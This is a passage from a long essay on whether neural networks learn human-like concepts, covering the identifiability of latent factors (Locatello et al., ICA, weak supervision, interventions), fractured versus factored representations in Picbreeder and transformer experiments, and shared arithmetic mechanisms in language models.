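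The dog case seems easy because "dog" is one word and the alternative is a clumsy phrase. Colour is harder. To an English speaker, a unit that responds to everything from pale sky to navy cloth seems to represent blue. An Italian speaker could describe the same unit as representing *azzurro*-or-*blu*, so whether the description contains an "or" depends on the language.

Many philosophers hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. For Ruth Millikan, the function comes from evolution, so a frog's visual state might represent flies because responding to flies helped its ancestors survive. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a problem for this account. In it, lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact duplicate of a living person, which behaves just as the person would but has no evolutionary history. If evolutionary history determines what a state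 represents, the duplicate's states represent nothing.

Networks have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, in which functions can also come from learning and feedback. Swampman's states would begin to represent things as he interacted with the world and some patterns of behaviour kept succeeding. Training could do the same for a network. If training rewarded the label "dog" for dogs and penalised it for horses, we have good reason to count the "dog" labels on the five horses as errors.

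But this solution reintroduces human categories, because people wrote the labels that determine what counts as an error. For a network that learned without labels, researchers would have to look at how later parts of the network use the state. If the state leads the network to predict barking, the network is treating the horse as a dog. Landau and Keren recommend this kind of analysis and argue that similar activity patterns in different networks cannot establish what the networks represent.

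### What keeps purposes in check

A category isn't useful just because people want it to be. A carpenter couldn't use the number of letters in a tree's name to predict whether its wood will rot. Dupré accepts this constraint, since he thinks a kind is better if membership in it helps us predict how a thing will behave. For example, someone who sees one orca eat a seal has reason to keep a pet seal away from other orcas.

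Some categories also serve many purposes. A jeweller, a dentist and an electrical engineer use gold for different purposes, but all need to distinguish it from brass. A nuclear engineer may have to distinguish isotopes, which are versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons, but each isotope still belongs to only one element. *Cultural consensus and intracultural diversity in ethnotaxonomy* notes that people often agree on how to group plants and animals, both within and between cultures. Speakers of English, Japanese, Mandarin and Hmong all distinguish natural things from artefacts when they judge how similar objects are, although their grammars classify nouns differently.

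This is a good answer to the claim that all categories are arbitrary, but Dupré does not make that claim. His disagreement with the natural abstraction hypothesis is about how far prediction narrows the choice of categories. For elements, prediction seems to leave almost only one classification. It leaves several for cedars and species, and enough for household containers that every language can have its own.

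### Telling inherited agreement from independent agreement

An experiment could help show which categories networks get from people and which form without human labels. Researchers could train several copies of a network on the same pictures, one with English captions, one with Italian captions, one with captions in a language that has only three colour terms, and one with no captions. If each network's borders between colours followed its captions, the agreement with people would come from the captions. If the network without captions placed its borders where human languages tend to, captions could not explain that agreement.

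The cameras still could be, because they imitate human colour vision. A stricter version would use sensors that respond to other wavelengths, on machines that record at random times and places. It would test for categories such as *tree* and *dog* as well as colours, and compare the results with those from photographs that people chose to take. Human concepts that still appeared after these changes would be much better candidates for natural kinds.

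AlphaZero comes fairly close to such a test, since it never saw a human game and so can't have copied its human chess concepts from people. However, people invented chess, and AlphaZero plays it on the same board and for the same purpose, to win. Programs that have rediscovered Newton's mechanics from recordings of moving objects have a similar limitation, because people had already decided which quantities to record.

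## Whether data alone can determine the right factors

Unless the learner makes further assumptions, unlabelled pictures do not contain enough information to determine the factors behind them, so even very good learners can end up with different factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had obtained a similar result in 1999.

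Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) give a simple example of quantities that are not identifiable. A computer simulates a coin flip by drawing a number from a bell curve and printing "tails" if the number is negative and "heads" otherwise. A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 produce heads 69% of the time, and so do a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. Even with unlimited flips, someone who sees only heads and tails can learn the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation but not the value of either.

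### Turning two factors by 45 degrees

Suppose a collection of apple pictures varies only in the apple's size s and its hue h, which runs from green to red. Both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Now define two new quantities:

u = (s + h)/√2 and v = (s − h)/√2.

Raising u alone makes the apple larger and redder, and raising v alone makes it larger and greener. On a chart with size on one axis and hue on the other, u and v are the same axes turned by 45 degrees. The probability density of an apple is

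p(s, h) = (1/2π) · exp(−(s² + h²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the centre of the chart. The cloud of apples is therefore round and looks the same from every angle. Since u² + v² = s² + h², u and v also follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1.

A program that draws apples from s and h needs only a small change to draw them from u and v. It first computes s = (u + v)/√2 and h = (u − v)/√2, then draws as before. An apple with s = 1 and h = 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0, and the two programs draw it identically. Each picture is also equally likely under both programs, so no method can determine from the pictures alone which program made them. Some variants of the β-VAE penalise total correlation, but it is zero for both pairs. A neural decoder could use u and v without being larger, because the conversion can be built into the weights of its first layer.

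This is another form of Goodman's problem with *grue* and *bleen*, because size is a mixture of u and v just as u is a mixture of size and hue.

### Factors that do not follow bell curves

The rotation works because the cloud is round. If size and hue are instead spread evenly over a range, the cloud is a square, and rotating it 45 degrees makes it a diamond. An apple with the highest possible u sits at a corner of the diamond, where v must be zero, so u and v are no longer independent.

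Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact. Mixtures of independent quantities tend to look more like bell curves than the quantities themselves, so ICA searches for the directions in which the data look least like a bell curve. If the observations are a linear mixture of independent factors that do not follow bell curves, ICA recovers the factors except for their order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues show ICA recovering four signals from four recordings, each a mixture of all four.

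But the pixels of a picture do not depend linearly on an apple's size. Once the mixture can be any smooth, reversible function, independence is too weak again, whatever the shape of the distributions. Locatello and colleagues show this by converting other distributions to bell curves and back. Suppose size and hue are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an apple scores 0.84 on both. Their construction has three steps:

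- Convert each score to the point on a bell curve with the same share of cases below it. Here both become 1.
- Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives 1.41 and 0.
- Convert back to the original scale, which gives 0.92 and 0.50.

Applying these steps to every apple produces two new factors that, like size and hue, are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Each new factor depends on both size and hue.

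Georges Darmois had found an even simpler construction by 1952. It starts with any two related measurements, such as people's height and weight, and replaces each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are evenly spread at every height, so they are independent of height. The construction also works if it starts from any mixture of the measurements. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out, this has the absurd result that any observed variable could count as an independent factor. In a picture, that variable could be the brightness of a single pixel.

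The theorem of Locatello and colleagues covers any number of independent factors z₁, …, z_d above one, as long as they have a probability density. It establishes that there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but

∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere.

Changing any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones, so a representation that separates the old factors must mix up the new ones. More pictures don't help determine which set is right, because both sets predict the same pictures with the same frequencies.

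Even specialists can overlook such alternatives. Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan published a theorem in 2021 stating that factors are identifiable if each can take its full range of values whatever the others are. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues found a counterexample, based on Hyvärinen and Pajunen's work, in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022). They spread two factors evenly over a square and twisted a disc in the middle, turning each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The points still fill the square evenly, but inside the disc each new factor mixes the two old ones. Wang and Jordan then added an assumption to their theorem.

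### Twelve thousand networks

The theorem rules out a guarantee of finding the right factors, but methods such as the β-VAE might still find them in practice. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained the β-VAE and five related methods on seven sets of images with known factors. These included the images of hearts, ovals and squares, a version of those images with patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* as the background, and a set of car images. On each set, they trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. The seeds set the starting weights and other random parts of training. This produced 12,600 networks, all with the same architecture.

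They then scored the networks on six measures of disentanglement, including the mutual information gap. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a lucky run with a bad setting beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Someone without labels would need another way to recognise the lucky runs, and Locatello and colleagues did not find one. Quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no clear relation to the scores. The researchers also took the setting that scored best on one dataset and used it on another. Models trained with that setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model only 59.3% of the time, and 54.9% when the scoring measure also changed.

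Increasing the methods' penalty generally made the dimensions of codes sampled from the encoder less dependent on each other, as intended. But researchers usually take the encoder's means as the representation, and for most methods the dimensions of these means became more dependent. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably reduce the number of labels needed for a later task, though Locatello and colleagues warn that this could change with methods that separate factors more reliably. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 networks and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions.

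I think the networks still had some useful bias, because some runs scored well. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a well-separated code, since only a few of the infinitely many possible rotations line up with the true factors. But the bias was too unreliable to depend on, even with images much simpler than photographs.

### Pairs of pictures

One way around the theorem is to give the learner pairs of pictures that differ in only some of their factors. Suppose two pictures show apples of the same hue but different sizes. The pair differs in one factor when described by size and hue, but in both when described by u and v. If some pairs share a hue and others share a size, only the description by size and hue keeps one factor fixed within each pair.

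In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved that pairs of pictures that differ in only some factors determine the factors, up to their order and a change of scale for each. The learner must know how many factors change in each pair but doesn't need to know which ones. The proof also assumes unlimited data, continuous and independent factors, and a smooth, reversible process that turns factors into pictures. Finally, the unchanged factors must vary enough from pair to pair that, for any given factor, there can be two pairs in which it is the only factor unchanged in both.

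Their practical method is a small change to the β-VAE. The encoder processes both pictures, and the program compares the two codes dimension by dimension. It treats the dimensions that differ least as unchanged and replaces each one's two values with their average, so the decoder has to reproduce the difference between the pictures from the remaining dimensions. If nobody knows how many factors changed, the program sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and the largest difference. In a study with more than 15,000 networks and five datasets, including real images of a robot arm, the method separated the factors reliably. It also let them choose good models without labels, which the 2019 methods could not do.

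A video camera can easily supply such pairs, since a robot may move one joint from one moment to the next and keep the others still. But which factors change separately depends on what the camera films. In a time-lapse of ripening apples, size and hue would change together in every pair, so nothing in the data would lead the learner to separate them. In benchmarks, people supply the information about which factors are separate by writing the program that sets which ones change.

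People can also help more directly by labelling some factors, pairing pictures that match on a chosen factor, or ranking two pictures by a factor. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, analysed when these kinds of help are enough to guarantee that the factors are separated. All of them require someone to have the factor in mind already.

### Times and places

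Time can help even if every factor changes from one frame to the next. Suppose the apples' size changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, and their hue changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. Size in one frame is independent of hue in the next. But the correlation between u in one frame and v in the next is

(0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4.

A learner that requires its factors to be independent across time as well as within each frame would therefore reject u and v. This result depends on the two factors changing at different speeds. If they changed at the same speed and followed bell curves throughout, u and v would also pass the test. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe later proofs that allow equal speeds, as long as the factors depend strongly enough on their own past and their distributions are far enough from bell curves.

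Labels for the context work in a similar way. Suppose size has a variance of 4 and hue a variance of 1 in one orchard, and the variances are swapped in another. Size and hue are independent in both. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the two variances, so it is +1.5 in the first orchard and −1.5 in the second. If the orchards supply equally many pictures, these covariances cancel out in the combined data, so a learner that doesn't know which orchard each picture came from could miss the dependence.

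The general proof compares contexts. In context τ, the log-probability of a picture x is

log p_τ(x) = Σ_i [b_i(s_i) + λ_{τ,i} q_i(s_i)] + log |det J(x)|,

where s_i is the value of factor i in the picture. The functions b_i and q_i describe the shape of its distribution, and the last term accounts for how the mixture stretches and squeezes the space of factors. Only the numbers λ depend on the context. Subtracting the equation for one context from the equation for another therefore removes the last term, which is where an unknown nonlinear mixture causes trouble. If there are more contexts than factors and they differ enough, the functions q_i of any rival set of factors must be linear mixtures of the true ones, and ordinary ICA can separate them. In the simplest models, q_i(s_i) is the square of the factor, so the learner would find out how far an apple's size is from the average but not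 whether the apple is large or small.

A clock or a location tag can supply this information without anyone naming a factor. The context could also be a country, a patient in a medical study or a class label. Someone still has to record the context, and it has to affect the factors in sufficiently different ways.

### Interventions

Factors are often not independent. If large apples are usually riper, they will usually be redder as well. Dyeing the apples a fixed shade of red breaks this link. In pictures of the dyed apples, size varies and hue is constant, but u and v both vary. Dyeing can also produce combinations, such as small red apples, that may never occur in the orchard.

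*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang, 2022) uses such changes in the range of possible values to prove that perfect interventions identify the factors up to order and scale. A perfect intervention sets a factor to a fixed value regardless of its usual causes. The result needs no assumptions about how the factors are distributed or depend on each other. Imperfect interventions leave each estimated factor mixed with a few others. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves, under further assumptions, that one perfect intervention on each of two factors is enough even if the learner isn't told which factor each intervention changed.

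Here the information comes from an experimenter, so the factors depend partly on the experimenter's tools. If one treatment changed only u and another changed only v, the same reasoning would favour u and v as the factors. Identifying the factors does not guarantee a correct causal model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a case in which the conditions of an identifiability theorem hold, but the resulting model does not correctly represent the experimenter's actions as interventions.

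### Restrictions on how factors combine

The remaining route is to restrict the function that turns factors into pictures, without adding data. If this function is linear, ICA works. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that, with as many observed variables as factors, a function that locally preserves distances and angles can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. Allowing nonlinear functions therefore requires a weaker restriction.

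Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, assume that each factor influences the picture independently of the others. In their mathematics, the change in the pixels caused by one factor is at right angles to the change caused by another. Suppose a small increase in size changes the pixels by an amount J_s and a small increase in hue changes them by J_h, and the two are at right angles. The effects of u and v are then at right angles only if

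|J_s|² − |J_h|² = 0,

that is, only if size and hue affect the pixels equally strongly. Otherwise the assumption rules out u and v. It excludes several of the standard counterexamples, but Ghosh and colleagues, a group that includes four of its five original proposers, call it only a first step towards a full proof of identifiability.

Another option is sparsity, which means favoring factors that each have few effects. In a picture of two apples, the size of the left one affects only pixels on the left, and the size of the right one only pixels on the right. A mixture of the two sizes affects both sides, so a learner that favors sparsity would choose the separate sizes. This helps less with the size and hue of a single apple, which affect many of the same pixels. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* develops sparsity conditions of this kind. Proofs in this area need some care. In *Some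 Remarks on Identifiability of Independent Component Analysis in Restricted Function Classes*, Buchholz found an error in earlier work that could not be repaired with the same approach.

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish between finding the same representation in every training run and finding the true factors. They prove that the first requires only a mild restriction on the network. If the network's outputs are identifiable and its decoder hardly distorts distances, different runs produce nearly the same code up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The remaining difference is at most proportional to √(2L + L²), where L measures the distortion. ICA can then remove the rotation if the code's components are suitable.

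To conclude from agreement that the factors are the true ones, the researchers must also assume that the process that generated the data hardly distorts distances. They applied ICA to the codes of a plain autoencoder, a network trained only to compress and rebuild its input. ICA separated factors on artificial benchmarks about as well as the best specialised methods. On microscope images of cells, it separated biological differences from the effects of processing the cells in different batches. These results suggest that the assumption is sometimes close enough to the truth, but researchers cannot confirm it from the images alone.

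### What next-token prediction can identify

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, asked whether this is enough to recover the concepts behind the text. In their model, hidden concepts c generate both the context x and the next token y. They prove that the language model's representation of the context is then approximately

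f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = c_i | x)]_i + b.

The brackets contain the log-probability, given the context, of every possible combination of concept values. A is a fixed matrix, and b is a constant. The result follows from how language models compute probabilities. The log-ratio of the probabilities of two tokens is a linear function of f(x), so with enough different tokens one can solve for f(x). The proof requires several assumptions:

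- The concepts are discrete, and once we know them, the context gives no further help in predicting the next token.
- The model predicts the next token perfectly, as it might with unlimited data, enough capacity and ideal training.
- The model's output vectors for different tokens are diverse enough to span the whole representation space.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
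- The tokens used in the proof suggest similar concepts when each is considered alone.
- Replacing one of these tokens with another after the same context hardly changes the log-probability of any combination of concepts.

The first assumption, the mediation condition for natural latents, is hard to satisfy. For example, "York" is likely after "New" for reasons beyond the topic, so the concepts would have to include such details of wording. Liu and colleagues call the concepts human-interpretable, but the proof doesn't depend on this and applies to any discrete variables that meet the conditions. The fifth assumption can't hold perfectly either, because the entries of A come from differences between the concepts that the tokens suggest, and A would be zero without those differences.

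Given enough diversity, two models of this type that make exactly the same predictions have the same final representations up to a linear transformation. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with almost the same predictions and very different representations. Real models only approximate the true probabilities, so the result for identical predictions does not by itself show that their representations are nearly alike.

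Even if all the assumptions hold, the matrix A is unknown. Suppose a representation contains two numbers, the log-odds that a text is French, ℓ₁, and the log-odds that it is formal, ℓ₂. For any invertible matrix M,

A · ℓ = (A · M⁻¹) · (M · ℓ),

so the same representation is also a linear mixture of ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ − ℓ₂. This is the rotation of size and hue again. The theorem explains why a linear probe could find French if a researcher supplies French and English examples, but a probe could find ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ just as easily.

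With many concepts, A also loses information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, far more than the few thousand dimensions of a typical language model's representation. A then has no inverse, so the log-probabilities can't all be recovered without further assumptions, even if A is known. Liu and colleagues leave the unmixing to future work, and *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proposes a method for it.

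Liu and colleagues tested one consequence of their theorem on several families of language models, including Llama and Pythia. They used 27 concepts for which other researchers had collected pairs of words that differ in just one respect, such as "man" and "woman". For each concept, they computed the average difference between a model's representations of the two words in a pair and trained a linear classifier to tell those representations apart. As the theorem predicts, each classifier's weights aligned much more with the difference for its own concept than with the differences for other concepts.

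This is weak evidence that the models single out human concepts. The classifiers and the differences came from the same pairs, so some agreement was expected, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular anyway. More importantly, people chose the 27 concepts. Liu and colleagues also looked for the concepts among features that sparse autoencoders found without labels. For all four types of autoencoder, the average correlation with the best-matching feature was below 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match.

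### Which factors real learners prefer

The impossibility theorem is about what data alone can determine, but real networks also have inductive biases, which make them favor some solutions over others. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), by the researchers who proved the theorem, notes that these biases may be enough to separate the true factors in practice. For this to work, the world must be such that the solutions the network favors are the right ones.

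The same theorem applies to people, but they learn from more than unrelated photographs. A child sees things move, can pick up an apple and turn it, and hears adults call it big or red. These experiences provide most of the extra information described above. A network trained on shuffled, unlabelled photographs has to rely on its architecture, its training algorithm and whatever structure the photographs share. The mathematics allows these to favour either size and hue or u and v, so researchers have to train networks to see what they learn.

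## Whether trained networks keep separate things separate

Two recent sets of experiments with small networks seem to give opposite answers. In one, networks trained by gradient descent to draw a skull had no separate parts for the skull's mouth and eyes, and didn't even treat its two matching sides as the same thing. In the other, networks trained to predict sequences of symbols separated the five hidden processes behind the sequences, without being given labels for those processes.

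### Two ways to draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, questioned the belief that a network's representations must improve as its performance does. They studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal coordinate x, vertical coordinate y and distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture.

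This makes the network unusually easy to inspect. Every neuron also produces a number for each pixel, and plotting those numbers gives a picture of what the neuron does across all the network's inputs. One neuron's picture might be a plain vertical band and another's the outline of the skull. Nobody could do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the site made the next generation by randomly changing the networks that drew them. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons and connections. Visitors had no set target, so someone who was breeding an egg and got something like a teapot could continue from the teapot.

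Kumar and colleagues took three of these networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rearranged each into standard layers without changing what it computes. For each one, they then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent. After 100,000 steps, the second network's skull looked the same as the original.

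The networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the pictures that individual neurons produce are irregular patchworks, and the left and right sides match only in the final output.

A single neuron is enough to make a picture symmetrical. Some Picbreeder neurons compute

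g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1,

which is 0.56 both at x = 0.5 and at x = −0.5. If the later neurons receive the horizontal position only through this one, the left and right sides will match whatever the other weights are. But a network can also produce matching sides by fitting each of them separately, and then a change to one weight may alter the left side without altering the right.

Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network's skull, changing a weight distorted the picture and nearly always broke its symmetry. For the apple, one weight in the Picbreeder network swung the stem around the top, while in the trained network, weights that changed the apple's size also changed the stem. Kumar and colleagues selected the paper's examples, but they tried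 to show typical ones and published the full set.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it has several unconnected mechanisms for one concept where a single mechanism would do, such as a network that counts bricks with one mechanism and apples with another. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, such as when changing the hair colour in an image generator also changes the leaves in the background. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both problems, possibly in large models too.

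One example comes from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When asked how many things someone has if they have 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When the objects were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered 10 in all three. GPT-4 gets such questions right. It may have a single mechanism for adding up objects, or separate mechanisms that cover more cases, and we can't tell which from its correct answers.

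The trained skull network may be organised along directions in the space of activations instead of by single neurons. To test this, Kumar and colleagues redescribed each layer by the directions in which its activations vary most, but this made the patterns only slightly tidier. When they also changed weights along random directions, the Picbreeder skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained network's skull still fell apart.

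A more serious problem is that the trained network saw only one skull, with its mouth in one position. That picture could not show that a mouth can open while the eyes stay the same, so nothing in training favored giving the mouth its own weight. The Picbreeder network came from many generations of varied pictures, and people chose which ones to keep at each step, so its weights may match human concepts partly because of those choices. Symmetry is a fairer test because it is visible in the single picture, and the network trained by gradient descent still did not use it.

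Evolution alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human choices. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which may be a sign of fracture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters, since the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls. They leave open whether a network trained on a large number of skull images would learn symmetry as a general rule.

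Three pictures from tiny networks show that two networks can behave identically on every input they were built for and still have very different internal parts. This evidence can't show how common fracture is in large networks.

### Training for regular patterns

In a follow-up, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get more regular representations from gradient descent. They added a second network, the "unified factored organizer", which compresses the main network's activity patterns and tries to rebuild them. The main network then minimises

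L = L_task + λ · L_rebuild,

where L_task is its error on the task, L_rebuild is the second network's error in rebuilding the patterns, and λ sets the balance between them. In one version, the second network has to squeeze each neuron's whole pattern through a layer of only two units. A simple, symmetrical pattern survives this better than an irregular one, so the main network can reduce its loss by making its patterns more regular. It can't do so by making them fainter, because the program rescales every pattern first.

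The second network could also reduce the error by learning to reproduce the irregularities, which would defeat the purpose. Sheppard and colleagues therefore train it only on the parts it already rebuilds best.

In successful runs, networks trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetrical internal patterns than ordinary training produced. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks shown in the paper drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One of them also had many neurons with redundant patterns. A network can therefore have regular patterns without having a unified representation, in which each thing would appear once.

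Sheppard and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to divide numbers modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. The transformers trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such networks typically memorise the training problems first and learn to solve the others much later, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half, compared with 8,000 for the best version of the new method. Without weight decay, the figures were 1,255,000 and 11,000, although two of the eight runs with the new method did not reach 99% within the limit of 4 million steps.

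This is good evidence that pressure towards regular patterns can speed up generalisation. It is weaker evidence about fracture, because Sheppard and colleagues did not test whether the faster networks had fewer duplicate mechanisms. In some versions, even a second network with fixed random weights made learning two to three times faster, so part of the gain may come from almost any kind of compression.

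### Five processes hidden in one sequence

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built sequences from known parts and checked whether transformers separated them. Five processes run side by side. Each has a hidden state that changes over time, and each emits a symbol at every step. Three of the processes use three symbols and two use four, which allows

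3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432

combinations. Every combination has its own token. A transformer that receives token 347 gets no sign that it stands for five separate symbols, and its only task is to predict the next token.

To predict well, it has to keep track of what the tokens so far reveal about the hidden states. For a process with three states, this means three probabilities. They must add up to 1, so two numbers are enough. There are two ways to extend this to five processes:

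- A joint representation tracks the probability of every combination of states. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and because the probabilities add up to 1, this takes 242 dimensions.
- A factored representation tracks each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

(Two of the processes have a more abstract kind of state, but the count is the same.) If the processes are independent, the factored representation loses nothing, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities:

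p(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅) = p₁(s₁) · p₂(s₂) · p₃(s₃) · p₄(s₄) · p₅(s₅).

Shai and colleagues measured how many dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in a transformer's activations. The number fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11. By this measure, a factored representation should need 10 dimensions and a joint one 135, since many of its 242 dimensions vary very little. The main transformer had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint representation, but one with 480 gave similar results. Each process had roughly its own two-dimensional part of the space, nearly at right angles to the others.

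The transformers also learned factored representations when the processes influenced each other in a chain. The tokens already seen carried all the information that linked the processes, so tracking each process separately still lost no information.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the processes impossible to separate perfectly. A genuine token is informative about all five processes and a random one about none, but the input doesn't show for certain which tokens are random. The best estimates for the five processes therefore depend on each other, and ten numbers are no longer enough to represent all the useful information. At every noise level tested, the transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this made their predictions less accurate. With little noise they stayed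 near ten dimensions, but with more noise they gradually used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Shai and colleagues take this as support for their factored world hypothesis, that transformers have an inductive bias towards factored representations even when other representations would predict better. A more modest reading is that training finds the simplest useful solution first and adds the rest later, in which case the early stage is evidence more about the order of learning than about a lasting bias. On either reading, the transformers separated the processes without labels. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data because the order of the tokens provides extra information.

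The experiment's conditions favoured separation, though, because the researchers built the factors in, supplied as many sequences as the training needed and knew what to look for afterwards. Nobody has a list of the true factors behind ordinary text, or knows whether it has any. Results were also less clear-cut for older architectures that read a sequence one step at a time, particularly in larger versions.

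### Do the results conflict?

Shai and colleagues present their work as a reason for the optimism that Kumar and colleagues question. But the two experiments' results are compatible, because the networks could learn different things from their training data and the researchers counted different things as parts.

The five processes vary constantly and in many combinations, so a network needs fewer dimensions if it separates them. The skull's mouth and eyes never vary, and for this reason alone a network could easily separate the processes but not the mouth and eyes. The architectures also differ. The skull networks are simple layered ones that handle each pixel independently, while a transformer combines information from a whole sequence.

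Shai and colleagues showed that information about one process is separate from information about another, which is evidence against entanglement. They did not test for fracture, which Kumar and colleagues also looked for. A network is fractured when it does the same job with several unconnected mechanisms instead of reusing one. Three of the five processes are of the same type, and a transformer could store its estimates for them separately but still update them with three unconnected mechanisms.

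The training objective also matters, at least in networks that predict the properties of molecules, where the same architecture can make a factor easy or hard to separate depending on its task. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) tested how well ten such networks separate a molecule's composition (which atoms it contains) from its geometry (mainly how they are arranged). Steier removed everything in the activations that composition could predict linearly, then used a linear probe on the remainder to predict an electronic property called the HOMO-LUMO gap. The probe explained between 8% and 53% of the variance, depending on the network. When one architecture trained on total energy instead of this gap, its score fell from 53% to 31%, and another's fell from 44% to 8%. Part of the drop is expected, because the high-scoring networks had trained on the same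 property that the probe was predicting.

### Reuse in language models

Arithmetic is a good place to look for fracture in larger models because the same sum can appear in many forms. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition mechanism in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta. When the prompt asks which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The model uses the same mechanism for plain sums and for days of the week.

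The mechanism represents a number by its position on several circles, each showing the remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. To add 6 and 8, it finds the sum's remainder on each circle separately, getting 0 for division by 2 and 4 for division by both 5 and 10. Together with a larger circle that covers 100 numbers, these remainders identify the sum as 14. When Goodfire's researchers changed the positions on the circles, the model named a different month, although they had to push the activity to many times its natural strength. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly found that three language models use one helix-shaped representation of numbers for both addition and subtraction.

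This is the opposite of fracture, but it isn't obviously a human concept. Few people work out the month by converting August to a number and taking remainders after division by 5. So a network can reuse one well-organised mechanism everywhere and still lack the concept people use for the task.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama models on arithmetic written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems. A small set of neurons in the later layers mattered for all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. In the largest model, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. But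 the copied activity may already have contained the answer, so this result doesn't show that the model computes the answer in the same way in both formats.

Each shared neuron follows a rule of thumb, such as responding when the result falls in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number, and the model produces its answer by combining many of these rules. Only 31% of the neurons followed exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats. Arithmetic in these models is therefore partly shared across formats, but within each format it is split among many rules rather than done by a single procedure.

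The overlap is much smaller when the numbers are spelled out. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words. For each format, they identified the 1% of units that most influenced the answer and compared them with the units for digits.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the units for digits |
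|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

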